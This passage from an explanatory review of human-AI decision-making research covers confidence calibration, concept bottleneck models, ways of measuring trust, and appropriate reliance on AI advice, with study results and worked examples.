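The charts did improve understanding. In a test at the end, 64.3% of the people who had seen them could identify the most influential fact for a particular person, while nobody in the other groups could. The group that saw the charts was also better at predicting the model's answers, but not at detecting its errors. Some of this advantage may come from selection, because people in this group had to pass a short test on reading the charts before taking part.

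The benefit of showing confidence could plausibly carry over to images, since 80% means the same beside a photograph as beside a table, though the bee experiment showed no such benefit. The gain in understanding is less likely to carry over, because a heatmap marks an area without identifying what the network found there, while a chart can show that the reason was "education". People also have some idea of how education affects salaries, but few know which parts of a bee distinguish its species.

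Concept bottleneck models make image data more like tabular data by first predicting named features, such as wing colour, and then computing the category from them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested a version that let people correct the features. In an unfamiliar image task, this version helped people mainly on images that the model got wrong. However, 30 of the 86 people who could correct the features never did so.

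### Confidence that is too high or too low

If people use confidence scores to decide when to follow advice, miscalibrated scores should mislead them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 126 people, who decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After each answer they saw the advice of an "AI" and could change their minds. The researchers had scripted the advice so that 70% of it was right, but gave each group a different average confidence:

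| | 60% confidence | 70% confidence | 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Misuse (accepting wrong advice) | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Disuse (rejecting correct advice) | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy, percentage points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

The calibrated advice was clearly the most useful. The misuse and disuse rates are better for comparing groups than for describing any one group, because they can't have the same denominator as the adoption rate. People who rejected 73% of correct advice and accepted 28% of wrong advice would have adopted between 27% and 28% of all advice, not 57%.

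Only about a quarter of the people given miscalibrated advice noticed the problem. In another experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice photographs. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration. Misuse of the overconfident AI fell to 31.6%, but disuse rose to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. People also trusted the miscalibrated AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. Warning people that confidence scores are wrong is therefore a poor substitute for correcting them.

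Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who saw advice with exaggerated confidence figures performed better than those who saw the original, roughly calibrated figures. They used two image tasks, recognising cities and periods of art, along with a text task and a table task. They fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose a formula for raising the displayed confidence without changing the recommended answer.

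The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on how much more accurate the advice is than the person. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, the advice was about 80% accurate and people alone were 64% to 73% accurate, yet people changed their responses only about half the time, so pushing them to follow the advice more often would tend to help. Li and colleagues' participants were about 65% accurate alone, only five points below their AI, so following it too readily could help them less. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and neither study tested it. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

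Better calibration may also have no visible effect on what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay a loan. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But people's trust ratings did not change significantly, and their decisions to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan followed the forecasts about as closely as before.

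Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues also adjusted for the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks, describes the perceived probability as

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With the study's value of γ = 0.71, people treat 90% as if it were about 79%, so the adjustment displays more extreme figures than the calibrated ones. It had no significant effect on trust ratings. The closer match doesn't prove that people made better decisions, because it was measured against the forecasts, not actual outcomes.

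### Asking people how much they trust a model

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on trust ratings with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each person saw 15 skin lesions with a melanoma score, a reliability score that measured how familiar the image was to the network, and an Integrated Gradients heatmap. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

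The examples made little difference. Only learning about the network's limits reliably affected ratings of individual cases, but it had no significant effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for existing differences between participants.

People did not get better at matching their trust to the network's performance over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, since they didn't learn the correct diagnoses. Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions, and the network's performance differed between sets. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, but about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust ratings of individual cases and the network's actual performance. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people noticed the differences in quality. But the distance would have varied between sets even if everyone had rated every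 case 70%, because the network's performance varied.

Participants separately rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but the three ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). People asked how much they trust a prediction may therefore be estimating its accuracy, or vice versa.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, showed people a network's accuracy figures, either alone or with a picture of its certainty about a whole collection of handwritten digits. Among 196 people, the picture made no significant difference to satisfaction or trust. Those who saw pictures of two networks placed more trust in the more certain one. The researchers count this as successful trust calibration, but an overconfident network would also look more certain. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 had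 looked at the number of uncertain points, and 29 had checked whether the digits labelled as uncertain were really hard to read, which is a better reason for trust.

### Agreement, switching and appropriate reliance

Many experiments measure trust by how often people agree with a model or switch to its answer. Papantonis and Belle argue that both rates measure reliance instead. In their salary experiment, people who switched to the model's answer reported 33% more reliance than those who did not, but only 5.5% more trust. Agreement is an unreliable measure even of reliance, because people may have reached the same answer on their own. In 29% of the cases where the person and the model agreed, people rated their reliance below 3 out of 7.

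To measure reliance, a researcher therefore needs the person's answer before the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when that answer and the advice disagree and one of them is correct:

| First answer | Advice | Person switches | Person doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct reliance on AI | Incorrect self-reliance |

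Most researchers who measure appropriate reliance ask participants for a first answer before showing them the advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 such studies and found that 20 used a procedure with more than one step. But asking for a first answer can itself reduce over-reliance, as Ventura and colleagues note. People who see the advice immediately, as many would in practice, may follow it more readily than the experiment suggests.

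Questionnaires measure attitudes, which may be only loosely related to behaviour. In a language task, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.26 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they used its explanations.

Neither a high trust rating nor a high switching rate shows that people follow the right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two thirds of the advice of a model that is right two thirds of the time. With the same reliance rate, they are always right if they reject exactly the wrong advice, but right only a third of the time if all the advice they reject is correct.

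An explanation can even raise accuracy without helping anyone to recognise a mistake. Suppose people choose between two categories and follow 80% of a model's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. An explanation makes the advice more persuasive and adds 10 points to both rates. If the model is right with probability *q*, accuracy is

*q* × (share of correct advice followed) + (1 − *q*) × (share of wrong advice rejected).

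| Model's accuracy | People's accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 86% | +8 |
| 70% | 74% | 78% | +4 |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 30% | 66% | 62% | −4 |

In every row, people follow correct advice 40 percentage points more often than wrong advice, with or without the explanation, so the explanation doesn't change their ability to tell the two apart. An experiment with a 90% accurate model would show a large benefit from the explanation, but the same explanation would do harm on a group of difficult images that the model usually gets wrong.

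In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall measure of appropriate reliance improved by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

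*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a way to separate the two effects. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits their shortfall into the loss from following the model too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell when they should follow it. In the example with two categories, the explanation changes only how often people follow the model.
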